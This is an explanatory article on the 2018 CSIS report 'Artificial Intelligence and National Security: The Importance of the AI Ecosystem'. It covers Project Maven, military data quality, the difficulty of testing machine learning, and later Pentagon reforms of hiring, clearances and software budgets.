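# The 2018 CSIS report "Artificial Intelligence and National Security: The Importance of the AI Ecosystem"

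## What the report is and the problem it addressed

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security: The Importance of the AI Ecosystem* is a policy study that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published in November 2018. Lindsey Sheppard, Andrew Hunter, Robert Karlén and Leonardo Balieiro asked what a defence organisation needs before artificial intelligence (AI) becomes useful to it. They answered that good algorithms are not enough without skilled people, usable data, systems the organisation can trust, money and a workable policy. They called these supports an AI ecosystem.

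CSIS is a bipartisan, non-profit think tank in Washington. Admiral Arleigh Burke and David Abshire founded it at Georgetown University in 1962, and it became independent in 1987. The study came from its Defense-Industrial Initiatives Group (since renamed the Center for the Industrial Base), a team within the International Security Program that studies military contracting and the companies that supply the armed forces. Hunter directed both the group and the study. Before joining CSIS, he worked on acquisition policy for the House Armed Services Committee and then, according to Federal News Network's *Interviews with leaders* (2019), ran the Pentagon's Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, whose job was to meet urgent needs of troops in the field. Sheppard, an associate fellow, had spent five years in defence research on simulation, electronic warfare and radar, according to a profile by ITIF, a technology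 policy think tank. Karlén was a research intern in Hunter's group. Hunter's background was in buying defence systems and Sheppard's in engineering them, and their study likewise focuses on adopting AI rather than designing algorithms.

CSIS planned to release the report at a public event on 5 November 2018, and Defense & Aerospace Report, a trade outlet, described it as recent in a notice on 12 November. The account below is based on the CSIS abstract, the authors' statements, and a summary of the report's conclusions in *Nurturing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an article from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research and analytics.

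### The setting in 2018

Early AI systems mostly ran on rules that programmers wrote by hand. To make software recognise a lorry in a photograph, a programmer had to state in code what makes something a lorry, and the software failed in cases the rules didn't cover. The summary that INFORMS printed gives this as the main limit of early AI. Machine learning replaces most of the rule-writing with examples. Engineers collect pictures labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the software until its own answers match. They no longer have to define a lorry, but they need thousands of labelled pictures and the computers to process them. Much of the work moves from writing code to preparing data, and an organisation with disorganised data can no longer make up for it by hiring better programmers.

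Project Maven was the Pentagon's first attempt to use current commercial machine learning in a war. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded it on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017). Its first task was to help analysts search drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. Work told the team to organise data labelling and obtain algorithms, find the necessary computing power, and fit the results into existing military programmes in 90-day sprints. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, told a conference in November 2017 that analysts were staring at screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time, according to Defense One's *Needed: U.S. Machine Intelligence Strategy* (2018). Gregory Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that a team of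 analysts working around the clock could exploit only a fraction of the data from a single drone. Maven's first algorithms reached analysts in early December 2017, just over six months after the project began, whereas most defence programmes take years.

On 27 June 2018 Patrick Shanahan, Work's successor as deputy secretary (not the general of the same surname), ordered the creation of a permanent office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. According to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018), the center would give the whole department common standards, tools, shared data and expertise, and coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. Maven became its first initiative, while Google was withdrawing from its Maven contract because employees objected that the work could help to target lethal strikes. Larry Lewis, an analyst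 at the research organisation CNA, told Breaking Defense that the new office would supply foundations the Pentagon lacked. He gave the example of data, saying that the armed forces collected a great deal of surveillance material but did not keep all of it, and often held the rest in formats that machine learning could not easily use.

Some people in the Pentagon supported part of the case for an AI ecosystem several months before CSIS published its study. Hunter and his colleagues named the missing foundations the "AI ecosystem," listed them more fully, and made them the study's main subject instead of a preliminary to discussing the technology.

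### The diagnosis

Hunter and colleagues began by saying that AI had started to deliver results within the previous decade, thanks to rapid progress in machine learning and the growing supply of data and computing power. They thought the excitement about AI had some basis, and they expected AI to affect the balance of power in both the world economy and military competition.

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security: The Importance of the AI Ecosystem* describes AI as "highly problem-specific and context-dependent", with progress in one field extremely hard to carry into another, even a closely related one. That description predates general-purpose language models and has aged, but the underlying difficulty was that a trained system learns the regularities of its examples and has little to go on outside them, as Maven illustrates. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team's daily work, said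 in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* that it was concentrating on 38 classes of object, chosen largely for the fight against the Islamic State. According to Allen, people had to label more than 150,000 images one by one for the first training sets, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. It needed so many because the footage varied in altitude, image resolution, viewing angle and the number of objects in the frame. Satellite image analysts, whose work looks much the same to an outsider, were already building their own version of Maven. Allen expected every successor within the Pentagon to need its own plan for acquiring and labelling a large training set.

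The report's main complaint was that enthusiasm for AI in government and business had drawn attention away from the structures that AI depends on. CSIS's web page for the project, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, said more bluntly that most public and private organisations were "woefully underinvested" in them. The page describes the shortfall as a debt that an organisation has to pay before it can adopt AI. The published summary of conclusions calls this "tech debt", more usually technical debt, meaning work on data and systems that an organisation put off and now has to do. Suppose an air force has let each squadron keep its maintenance records in its own format for twenty years, which spared it the work of agreeing on a common one. If it then tries to train a system to predict engine failures, it will find that the records can't be combined until that work is done.

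Maven supports the report's argument, though in a slightly different way from the one Sheppard suggested. In *AI is a national security priority*, a 2019 article for The Hill, she wrote that agencies had seen early successes in data-rich fields where parts of the ecosystem already existed, and that Maven succeeded by using an existing trove of data when image recognition had become good enough. The data did exist, but the video had no labels. Allen also reports that the Pentagon had spent billions of dollars on cloud computing that was not built for training AI, so the team had to assemble its own computing clusters from scratch. Maven looks more like a small team that built just enough of the ecosystem for one purpose, with a budget of about $70 million and unusual freedom, than like an organisation drawing on supports it already had.

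Allen was more optimistic than the CSIS report. He took Maven as clear proof that existing AI was ready to transform many national security missions, and he predicted a hundred imitators. But he warned that they would fail if they copied only the technology and not the small team, the outside partnerships and the constant testing with users. The CSIS report makes the same point, and differs from Allen mostly on how fast the rest of the Pentagon could follow.

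The evidence from the following year is mixed. General Shanahan, by then director of the new Center, told a Senate subcommittee in his 2019 testimony, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, that his staff were already applying tools and lessons from Maven to wildfires and hurricanes. According to the diagnosis, this kind of transfer between fields is very hard, although he described moving tools and experience, not a finished system. The Center started its predictive maintenance work with one family of helicopters, the H-60, partly because there were enough data on it to train algorithms, so the state of the data still limited which problems the Pentagon could take up.

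The INFORMS article adds a civilian example that supports the same point, though it relies on testimony from an unspecified number of users. Researchers who had worked with IBM's Watson reported that people had to prepare a great deal of data before it could contribute anything meaningful, and its record in real applications seemed to have fallen short of its developers' hopes.

The idea of a debt, meaning work that people know how to do but have postponed, fits one part of the diagnosis badly. David Sparrow, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses who sat on the panel at the report's launch, said of testing machine-learning systems, "We don't know how to test." If Sparrow was right, an organisation could not have solved this problem in 2018 by spending more, because the methods did not exist yet. The authors seem to have recognised this, since they gave government the job of developing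 tools to establish that AI is reliable.

### What the authors meant by an AI ecosystem

The report formally defines an AI ecosystem as having four parts: a skilled workforce with managers who understand the technology; the digital capability to capture, handle and exploit data; a technical foundation of trust, security and reliability; and an investment environment and policy framework in which AI can flourish. These parts support the algorithm, which is not itself included in the definition.

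All four parts had a counterpart in Maven. None of its six founding members was an expert in AI or computer science, so they began by finding expert partners in companies, in universities and among the military's drone analysts. The labelled images and computing clusters supplied the digital capability. To make the system reliable, the team gave unfinished versions to analysts who knew the video from the Middle East, and changed course when the analysts found faults. On money and policy, Cukor said that "you don't buy AI like you buy ammunition" and that rapid acquisition powers gave the department about 36 months to work out what government should do itself and how best to bring in industry.

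Descriptions of the report's AI ecosystem do not always list the same parts. The project page lists reliability, digital capability, a skilled workforce and ethical guidelines, but not investment. The published summary groups its findings under trust, security, people, digital capability and policy. The consultant Douglas Samuelson begins his INFORMS article with a narrower version, consisting of trained people, users who work with developers during design, and sufficient training data. His version is easier to remember, but it omits money and policy, the parts that a single office cannot supply for itself.

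The report also uses "ecosystem" both for things that belong to one organisation, such as a workforce or a database, which its managers can improve, and for things that belong to a country, such as an investment environment. The summary of conclusions uses both senses. It recommends that the US government strengthen "its own AI ecosystem" and, a few lines later, that it protect the private-sector ecosystem of the United States and its partners. Readers who want to act on the advice therefore have to check whose ecosystem each recommendation concerns.

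### How CSIS made the study, and who paid for it

Hunter's group held a series of working roundtables and consulted people in the defence community. The discussions covered five topics: a conceptual framework for uses of AI, national security investment in a competitive world, obstacles to adoption, managing AI in operation, and other countries' approaches. In an interview for the INFORMS article, Hunter said that capturing all of this had been a challenge, and that the team had tried "to create an overarching concept and narrative". That concept is the ecosystem, which is a way of organising what informed people said and was not itself measured.

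Policy research is often done this way. In 2024, for example, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and two other Georgetown bodies held private roundtables for a report on how federal agencies use, buy and staff AI. The method is good at identifying the obstacles practitioners meet, and it can reveal problems that never reach an official document, such as a data set that only one office may see. It is poor at showing how common an obstacle is or which one does the most damage. To establish that weaknesses in supports such as data and staffing hold AI back more than weak algorithms do, a researcher would have to compare many projects, including failures, and see whether those with better data and staff did better using similar technology. The CSIS diagnosis is therefore best read as a well-informed hypothesis that fits the cases then available. In December 2018 the Joint Artificial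 Intelligence Center hired the RAND Corporation to help analyse the Defense Department's position in AI, a study nearer to an audit. General Shanahan told senators that by March 2019 the RAND team had completed a first round of data collection across the department and was preparing interviews.

Thales USA, the American arm of the French defence and electronics company Thales, paid for the work. In its press release, Thales called the result "an independent report", described itself as "a global player in AI", and said that supporting the study would help it take part in the discussion. CSIS's *Financial Information* states a policy of naming a project's sponsors on its publication pages, and the page for this report names Thales. A supplier like Thales stands to gain if defence ministries spend more on data systems and on AI that users can trust, and the same press release promotes the company's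 own "explainable" AI. But the report also urged the government to spread its investments among small and medium-sized data science firms as well as the largest technology and defence companies, which is less obviously in a large contractor's interest.

### Two reports with similar subjects

CSIS had published another report on AI strategy eight months earlier, and the two are easy to mix up. Its Technology Policy Program launched *A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States* on 1 March 2018, with support from the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. The sponsor was more directly involved in writing that report. Three of the four people CSIS lists on its publication page worked for Booz Allen, whereas CSIS identified none of the November study's authors as a Thales employee.

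In the March report, which has a wider scope, Crumpler, Kinnucan and colleagues covered defence, education, health care and the economy, and asked how the United States could keep its lead in AI while managing the risks. Josh Elliot of Booz Allen, a co-author, told Defense One that the government's existing plan, from October 2016, had "kind of gone stale" while China and other countries announced their own strategies. AIwire's *Report Calls for U.S. AI Strategy Based on Trust* lists the main recommendations: public money for long-term research that companies have little reason to fund, training in computer science, more open government data, and standards for safety and ethics.

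Several of these reappear in the November study, especially the money for early research and the concern with skills and data. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a briefing for Congress from April of that year, can also be confused with the November study because it has the same main title. It surveys the military uses of AI then in development or operation, including software that helped identify targets faster in Iraq and Syria. Hunter and his colleagues were more concerned with the organisation that has to make such software work.

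## Preparing an organisation to use AI

Four of the CSIS report's five groups of findings (people, digital capability, trust, and security) describe work that an organisation's leaders can start themselves. The fifth, policy, is mostly a matter for government. Each published finding is only a line or two long. Sheppard filled in much of the detail over the next two years, and people who build and test military AI have since added their own evidence.

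### People

Hunter and colleagues wanted a workforce with technical training, suitable tools and "domain expertise", or knowledge of the job that the AI will help with. A team that wants to predict engine failures needs someone who can train a model and someone who knows which faults ground an aircraft and which boxes on the maintenance form mechanics fill in without checking. One person rarely has both kinds of knowledge. As Sheppard wrote in The Hill, the skills for AI often differ drastically from the skills for the mission.

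Ryan Lewis, a panellist at the report's launch, worked at CosmiQ Works, a laboratory that applied machine learning to satellite images. He told INFORMS that a team had to choose a suitable measure of success as well as build a model. If ten in every thousand frames of drone video show a lorry, a program that never reports a lorry is right 99% of the time but useless, because it misses all ten. An engineer who doesn't know the mission might accept the 99%, but an analyst would ask how many of the ten frames the program found.

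Erin Hawley, another panellist, thought organisations could manage with fewer specialists. Her company, DataRobot, sold software that builds and compares hundreds of models automatically, and she suggested using it to sort the government's backlog of security clearance applications. The software would learn from past decisions and pick out the applicants most likely to get a clearance. Such tools reduce programming work, but a model trained on past decisions also copies the mistakes in them, and an organisation needs someone who knows the clearance process to notice those mistakes.

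The report also warned users to expect "early sub-optimal performance". The first version of a model is often poor because nobody can foresee every kind of example it will need. If it mistakes water tanks for lorries, the team adds labelled pictures of water tanks and trains it again. Cancelling the project after the first trial wastes what the team learned from it. It is reasonable, though, to continue only if errors fall from one round to the next.

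How an organisation treats its technical staff is one sign of whether it is ready to use AI. In *Accelerating the Defense Department's AI Adoption*, a 2020 brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sheppard reported that Pentagon managers recruiting such staff often couldn't judge the candidates, and that it was unclear where the recruits would work. Federal hiring rules and pay explain only part of the difficulty. In the Hudson Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2019), a panel discussion, she recalled a senior data official at Special Operations Command who had argued for rewarding programmers and then said "we need to let the nerds get promoted". She took the remark as a sign that the command did not yet value the skills it was asking for. By then, the Air Force had begun to treat programming like a foreign language, with incentive pay and suitable postings for skilled coders.

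### Digital capability

An organisation has to manage and integrate its data before it trains a model. Hunter and colleagues called database management and information integration the foundation, and the way to reduce technical debt. According to Sheppard, the Pentagon often did not gather the data that AI needed, and much of what it had was "dirty", by which she meant siloed, flawed and unstructured. Siloed data sit in separate systems that don't exchange records, and unstructured data, such as free-text notes, lack consistent fields that a program can compare.

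The Marine Corps ran into the first problem when it studied which of its Humvees to retire. Its analysts wanted to compare how much each vehicle had been driven with how often it had needed repair, but the two sets of records were in different systems. The serial numbers didn't match, so the analysts couldn't use 42% of the data, according to the Marine Corps Gazette's *You Need Clean Data* (2019). Losing that data could also bias the result. If the units that kept the worst records drove their vehicles hardest, a model trained on the remaining 58% would underestimate wear.

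Errors are harder to repair than mismatched labels. In *Dirty Data*, Army data scientists Callahan, Canchola and colleagues (2026) examined 196,516 observations from the Army's records for 4,097 bulldozers. More than 82% of the observations were useless, and about 62% of the bulldozers had obvious anomalies, such as an odometer that ran backwards. They also found that in a typical month over half of the entries for maintenance labour were 0.1 or 0.2 hours (6 or 12 minutes). Most entries were under an hour, even for jobs that should take several. Soldiers had to log their hours but gained nothing from logging them accurately, and the Army judged their commanders on the totals. A few very high entries offset the many tiny ones, so the totals looked plausible.

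Putting all of this on one platform would not correct it. The U.S. Army's *Army Sustainment Enterprise's Delayed Approach to Data Modernization* praises the service's main logistics system for recording maintenance uniformly, down to the individual part, but Callahan and colleagues took their implausible labour hours from the same system. A common format lets analysts combine records, but it doesn't show whether soldiers entered accurate data. Another Army article, *Show Me the Data!*, is more hopeful and describes a growing shift towards accurate reporting.

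Callahan and colleagues proposed changing what soldiers get out of the data. Their example is an experimental platform that tracks aviation mechanics' training, which units had previously recorded on paper. Mechanics could see their own progress, and the software filled in much of the paperwork. The platform has collected data since 2023, and its developers have used the data to build a model that predicts a mechanic's capability. The article gives no error rate for the new data to compare with the bulldozer figures, so the improvement is plausible but unmeasured.

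Staff also need computers that let them work with the data. In 2020 Sheppard pointed out that Pentagon computers did not come with Python, a programming language widely used in machine learning, and that employees lacked permission to install it. Leaders can check for this problem by asking an analyst to open the organisation's own data and run a short program on it from an ordinary work computer. Another sign of trouble is people moving information between systems by hand. Fortune (2025) described Pentagon analysts who would "literally swivel-chair between multiple different computers" and paste what they found into slides.

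Data systems also need upkeep. The Pentagon built the Advana platform to bring together data on logistics, finance and readiness. Current and former officials told Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) that staff cuts were crippling its progress, and one person said contract staff had been cut by 80%. Even before the cuts, 49% of defence and intelligence staff in a survey cited by Sheppard named the budget as the main constraint. Computing power also costs money, and DefenseScoop describes it as a major bottleneck to spreading AI through the armed forces.

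### Trust

How well users need to understand an AI system's workings depends on what they use it for. If a program picks out promising frames of video, an analyst can check its choices by looking at the frames. An officer who receives a system's warning of an incoming missile has only seconds to decide and can't check it in this way, so the officer needs to know beforehand when the system is dependable.

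*The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) distinguishes four reasons for wanting an explanation. Engineers want to find the cause of a fault, and commanders want to predict what the system will do. Someone has to establish the conditions under which it is dependable, and the people working alongside it need reasons to rely on it. An explanation detailed enough for an engineer may be useless to a commander. A buyer should therefore ask who needs the explanation and for what, instead of asking for "explainable AI" in general.

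Hunter and colleagues wanted trust to cover the algorithm, the data and the outcomes, because a check on one can miss a fault in another. Haugh and colleagues mention image systems that "learned" to tell American from Russian military equipment by whether the photograph was brightly lit. The training procedure had worked as designed. The systems would also have passed tests on more photographs from the same collection, because the lighting would still have differed between the two groups. Finding the fault required examining the data or testing the systems on photographs taken elsewhere.

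Users must also know how an opponent could fool the system. Sheppard gave the example of a stop sign with a sticker on it, which a self-driving car's computer vision can mistake for a speed limit sign even though a person still sees a stop sign. The model labels images using patterns it has learned, and an attacker can look for a small change to the image that changes the label. Haugh and colleagues suggested a military equivalent, in which an enemy repeatedly sets off a drone's collision avoidance by creating the illusion of nearby objects. An operator who knows of this trick can compare the reading with another sensor.

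Poor documentation is a warning that an organisation has not done this work. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends that developers write a "model card" that lists a model's intended uses and known weaknesses, and a "data card" that describes where the training data came from and how the team processed them. Without either card, users have little basis for deciding when to rely on the model.

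### Security

Developers want to try new software, operators want systems that don't change without notice, and security staff want as few openings for an intruder as possible. Hunter and colleagues advised balancing these needs and making cybersecurity everyone's responsibility. The missing Python is an example of security rules overriding developers' needs. *Trust Algorithms?*, an article about the Army's own AI engineers, also reports that even those who obtained data could not install software or configure their machines. These restrictions exist because downloaded software can carry hostile code. A separate development environment with approved tools would meet most of the needs of both developers and security staff.

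Access to data involves a similar conflict, between protecting data and sharing it. Hunter told INFORMS that siloed organisations kept classified data under heavy protection, and that training AI would require "much more openness and sharing". If two agencies each hold a few hundred pictures of a rare missile launcher, neither may have enough to train a reliable model, and secrecy rules may stop them from pooling the pictures. Pooling is also risky, because an intruder who breaks into the combined collection gets everything. According to *Trust Algorithms?*, a shared platform would not be enough without a quick process for deciding which engineers have a "need to know".

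Hunter feared that China had an advantage because its government could combine data freely. But legal control over data does not make the records accurate or compatible, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

Language models have since eased one part of the problem. A company can train a model mostly on unclassified text and then install it on a classified network, as Anthropic did with its model Claude. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified use, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Defence staff can have such a model summarise secret documents without first training it on them, though they still need permission to give it the documents. Hunter's point still holds for the pictures of the missile launcher.

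### The testing problem

Sparrow's remark that nobody knew how to test machine-learning systems was based on the number of trials needed. He told INFORMS that an army can't fire a hundred million artillery rounds to show that fewer than one in 10 million fails. The smallest useful test would take somewhat fewer rounds, but still too many to be practical.

Let *p* be the chance that a single round fails. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* rounds in a row all work is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs a run so long that a system failing at rate *p* would get through it only 5% of the time:

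(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

For a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, *n* is about 30 million trials without a failure. At one trial a second, day and night, the test would take nearly a year. One failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million trials. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, so 30 million frames from one drone flight would not qualify, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

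Engineers don't test artillery this way, because they have a theory of how shells behave. They know from physics which conditions strain a shell most, so they can fire a modest number in extreme heat or from a worn barrel and infer how it will perform in milder conditions. Sparrow said that AI had no such theory, and in 2025 the Department of Defense still agreed. Its testers know that an aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, but for most machine learning they have no way to predict where abrupt changes will occur. A model may be right on two similar images and wrong on a third that lies between them. Standard test plans, which sample a few points and treat behaviour between them as smooth, tend to make such a model look more predictable than it is.

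Testers have partial substitutes for a theory. Haugh and colleagues describe a tool that runs a system's software in a simulation and searches for situations where it does badly, so that testers can concentrate expensive physical tests on those. This finds failures much faster than random trials, but it can't show how rare the remaining ones are, and it depends on a realistic simulation. Mathematical proof can guarantee particular properties, such as that a weapon never fires while its turret is turning, but only for fairly small systems. A separate monitor, once tested, can also watch the system in use and step in before it does harm.

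Retraining makes testing harder still. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, and a change that helps it recognise water tanks can also alter how it handles lorries. Test results for the old version are therefore only indirect evidence about the new one. Testers would have to repeat the 30 million trials unless they could show that the change had not affected the relevant behaviour. The need to retest conflicts with the advice on people, which was to improve a model through repeated use. The Department of Defense concludes that fixed test configurations are "a thing of the past" and that test teams must stay in place after a system enters service.

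By the same formula, AI is easier to adopt for tasks where more failures are acceptable. If one failure in a hundred is acceptable, about 300 trials without a failure are enough. A leader who cannot pay for better tests can choose work in which mistakes do little harm and a person can catch them.

### What Project Maven proves

Maven is weaker evidence for the importance of the AI ecosystem than it seems, because it had both plenty of video and, as Sheppard acknowledged, image recognition good enough to search it. In the ITIF podcast *AI and Defense Innovation, With Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan* (2021), Shanahan recalled that commercial companies told the Pentagon the technology it needed was already available. One success can't show whether the video or the image recognition mattered more. Failures would help to separate the two, and in *The Biggest Mistake the Pentagon Made in Early AI Adoption*,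 Hultz (2026) argues that many early projects stalled because of fragmented, outdated data systems. His account supports the CSIS diagnosis, although a count of projects with good and bad data would be stronger evidence.

Maven shows that a small team can turn raw data into usable data within months. But its method worked because the video had recorded what the team needed to know, so people could label the lorries they saw in old frames. Labelling can't recover the distance a bulldozer travelled from an odometer reading that runs backwards, or a repair that a mechanic never wrote down. An organisation with gaps and errors like these has to change how it records its work and then wait for better records to build up, which can take years.

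Two methods may shorten the wait for training data. At the Hudson Institute in 2019, Colonel Jeff Kojac of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center said that developers were already training algorithms on synthetic data (artificially generated examples). Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, described work on systems that learn from a handful of examples. Both methods need some real data to check the results.

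Language models give organisations a broader way to avoid labelling their own training data, because their developers have already trained them. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon now uses AI to draft the reports that Congress requires of it, and the number of these reports grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. No one had to label 150,000 images for this. Putting such tools into daily use still depends on the organisation. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration* reports that the Army's chief data and analytics officer told an audience that speed came less from having the best algorithm than from fitting AI agents easily into the workflow. The organisation's records also still matter, because a model that drafts a report on the Army's bulldozers will take their mileage from the Army's records.

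## What the report asked of the US government, and what has been done

The report's policy recommendations deal mostly with matters that no single office controls, such as hiring law, the federal budget and foreign investment. Hunter and colleagues gave no deadlines or measures of success, so anyone checking progress has to choose a test for each recommendation. A reform that came after November 2018 did not necessarily result from the report, since some reforms were already under way by then and others can be traced more clearly to other sources.

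Much of the recent evidence concerns the AI strategy that Pentagon head Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026) sent it to the senior leadership, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists seven "Pace-Setting Projects", strong demands for access to data, and more computing power among the strategy's main parts. Project leaders must show senior officials their progress every month, starting in July 2026, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

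### Hiring and security clearances

A company engineer can't train a model on secret imagery without a security clearance. The company has to pay the engineer during the wait for one, and the engineer may leave for another job. Hunter and colleagues therefore asked for faster clearances as well as better hiring rules.

In a December 2019 law, now in the U.S. Code, Congress set a goal for officials to decide 90% of secret clearance cases within 30 days and 90% of top secret cases within 90 days by the end of 2021. In the second quarter of fiscal 2019 (January to March), a secret clearance took 234 days on average and a top secret clearance took 422, according to *How Long Does It Take to Process a Security Clearance* (2019), an article on ClearanceJobs, a news and jobs site for people with clearances.

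Later figures on waiting times don't all measure the same thing. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95% of federal background investigations and reports waiting times for contractors' staff to an industry committee. ClearanceJobs explained in November 2019 that these were averages for the fastest 90% of cases. DCSA (2021) slides and ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) continue the series. ClearanceJobs reported that by the third quarter of fiscal 2026 the agency had switched to averaging all cases. The officials in charge of reforming the process, the Performance Accountability Council, give government-wide averages in their *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

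| Period | People covered | Cases averaged | Secret (days) | Top secret (days) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2019 | Industry | Fastest 90% | 234 | 422 | ClearanceJobs |
| Jul–Sep 2019 | Industry | Fastest 90% | 181 | 295 | ClearanceJobs |
| 2021 | Industry | Fastest 90%, miscalculated | 112 | 181 | DCSA |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | Industry | Fastest 90% | 156 | 227 | ClearanceJobs |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | Whole government | Fastest 90% | 85 | 148 | Performance Accountability Council |
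| Apr–Jun 2026 | Industry | All | 197 | 243 | ClearanceJobs |

Between early 2019 and late 2025, the wait for a secret clearance fell by a third and the wait for a top secret clearance fell by 46%. Comparing these two periods is fair because their figures cover the same group on the same basis. About two-thirds of each improvement had happened by September 2019.

The 2021 figures understate how long clearances took. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) that DCSA had miscalculated its averages from fiscal 2020 to 2024. DCSA should have dropped the slowest tenth of cases overall and then averaged each phase over the rest, but it also dropped the slowest cases within each phase. A case with a quick investigation but a slow final decision could therefore be left out of the average for decisions. At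 one agency, the error lowered the reported average for initial paperwork from 36 days to 28. DCSA corrected its method from fiscal 2025, so the error doesn't affect the comparison between early 2019 and late 2025.

The government clearly missed the legal objective. If officials had decided 90% of secret cases within 30 days, the fastest 90% would have averaged 30 days or less, but in late 2025 they averaged 156. The government-wide averages also miss the council's newer targets of 40 and 75 days. Those averages are lower than the industry figures because they include many military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out. They may be provisional, since Jones noted in *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide on another jobs site, that the council had first printed 85 and 148 as projections.

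The higher industry figures for spring 2026 partly reflect the inclusion of the slowest cases. The average secret case spent 59 days in investigation and 117 waiting for a decision, so hiring more investigators would address less than half of the delay. Pending investigations are also rising again. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives an increase from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000, although the council's main report for the same quarter shows only 121,000.

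The government has done more for people who already hold clearances. In early 2019 a top secret reinvestigation took 582 days. DCSA stopped offering these periodic checks, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026 and moved to continuous automated ones. Many new staff can also start work after a preliminary decision. The council puts the share at about 80%, but only around half of agencies supplied data. Jones found no published waiting time for the temporary clearances that contractors use.

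The government has partly reformed the security clearance process, but the CSIS report deserves little credit for it. GAO put the process on its High-Risk List in January 2018, and officials started the current reform programme that March, eight months before CSIS published the report. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (July 2026) still listed personnel vetting as an area needing urgent attention.

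Hiring reform is also partly done. Special hiring routes exist, but even the expedited ones routinely take three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). That can be too slow for a project that needs a specialist from an AI company. One scheme lets the government borrow staff and share their cost, but it excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. The Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that the Pentagon had not defined its AI workforce, which makes it hard to identify the AI staff it already has or to measure shortages.

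### Software budgets

Congress gives the Pentagon separate money for research and development, for procurement, and for operations and maintenance. This suits a tank, which engineers design, a factory builds and mechanics maintain. Software doesn't pass through these stages in order. A team that retrains a model because it mistakes water tanks for lorries is both repairing a product in service and developing a new version, and it may have maintenance money left but no development money. The Pentagon also starts preparing each budget about two years before it spends the money, before anyone knows what faults will appear. Hunter and colleagues wanted a budget process that would let the government buy unfinished software and keep improving it.

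The recommendation has been partly carried out. Since fiscal 2021, Congress has let a small group of pilot programmes pay for writing, running and improving software from one fund, but ordinary software programmes still cannot. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, deserves more credit for the idea than CSIS. Congress ordered the board's software study in 2017, the year before the CSIS report, and the board proposed a single budget category in 2019. In March 2025 Hegseth made the Software Acquisition Pathway, a faster buying procedure, the default for software. This changed how officials run software programmes, but not which budget categories they may use to fund them.

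The 2026 strategy makes the mismatch worse. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's paper on buying military AI, highlights the strategy's "30-day AI Model Parity requirement", under which the newest models should be available to the department within 30 days of public release. A budget prepared two years earlier cannot name those models. Buying a commercial model as a service avoids some of the difficulty because the supplier does the development, but a military team that trains its own model still faces all of it.

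Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The board can't merge the budget categories, because Congress sets those in law.

### Many suppliers

Hunter and colleagues gave two reasons for buying from small and medium-sized data science firms as well as from the largest companies. AI was so specific to each problem that a firm good at satellite images might be no help with engine repairs. The field was also too young for anyone to know where the breakthroughs would come from. Hunter also wanted the government to support a range of methods, and told INFORMS that people shouldn't "limit our imaginations to the way machine learning is done today".

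General-purpose models have weakened the first reason. According to an official cited in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), computer vision raised the number of targets Maven could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. These figures do not measure whether the targets were correct or worth striking, but they show that a general-purpose model can speed up a specialised military system. The same model can draft reports and write code, so the Pentagon no longer needs a different supplier for every task.

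The first reason still applies to small devices. A drone can't carry the computers that a large model needs. According to Steckler, the best object detection models for such devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, and the ones in use mainly recognise predefined categories. A specialised firm can still do valuable work on these devices.

The second reason has held up better, though not quite in the way the report described. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Two of the four, Anthropic and xAI, did not exist in 2018. But the breakthrough came from laboratories that could spend enormous sums on computing, not from small data science firms. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* argues that the economics of AI now give large incumbents a clear advantage because they control computing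 infrastructure, training data and distribution channels.

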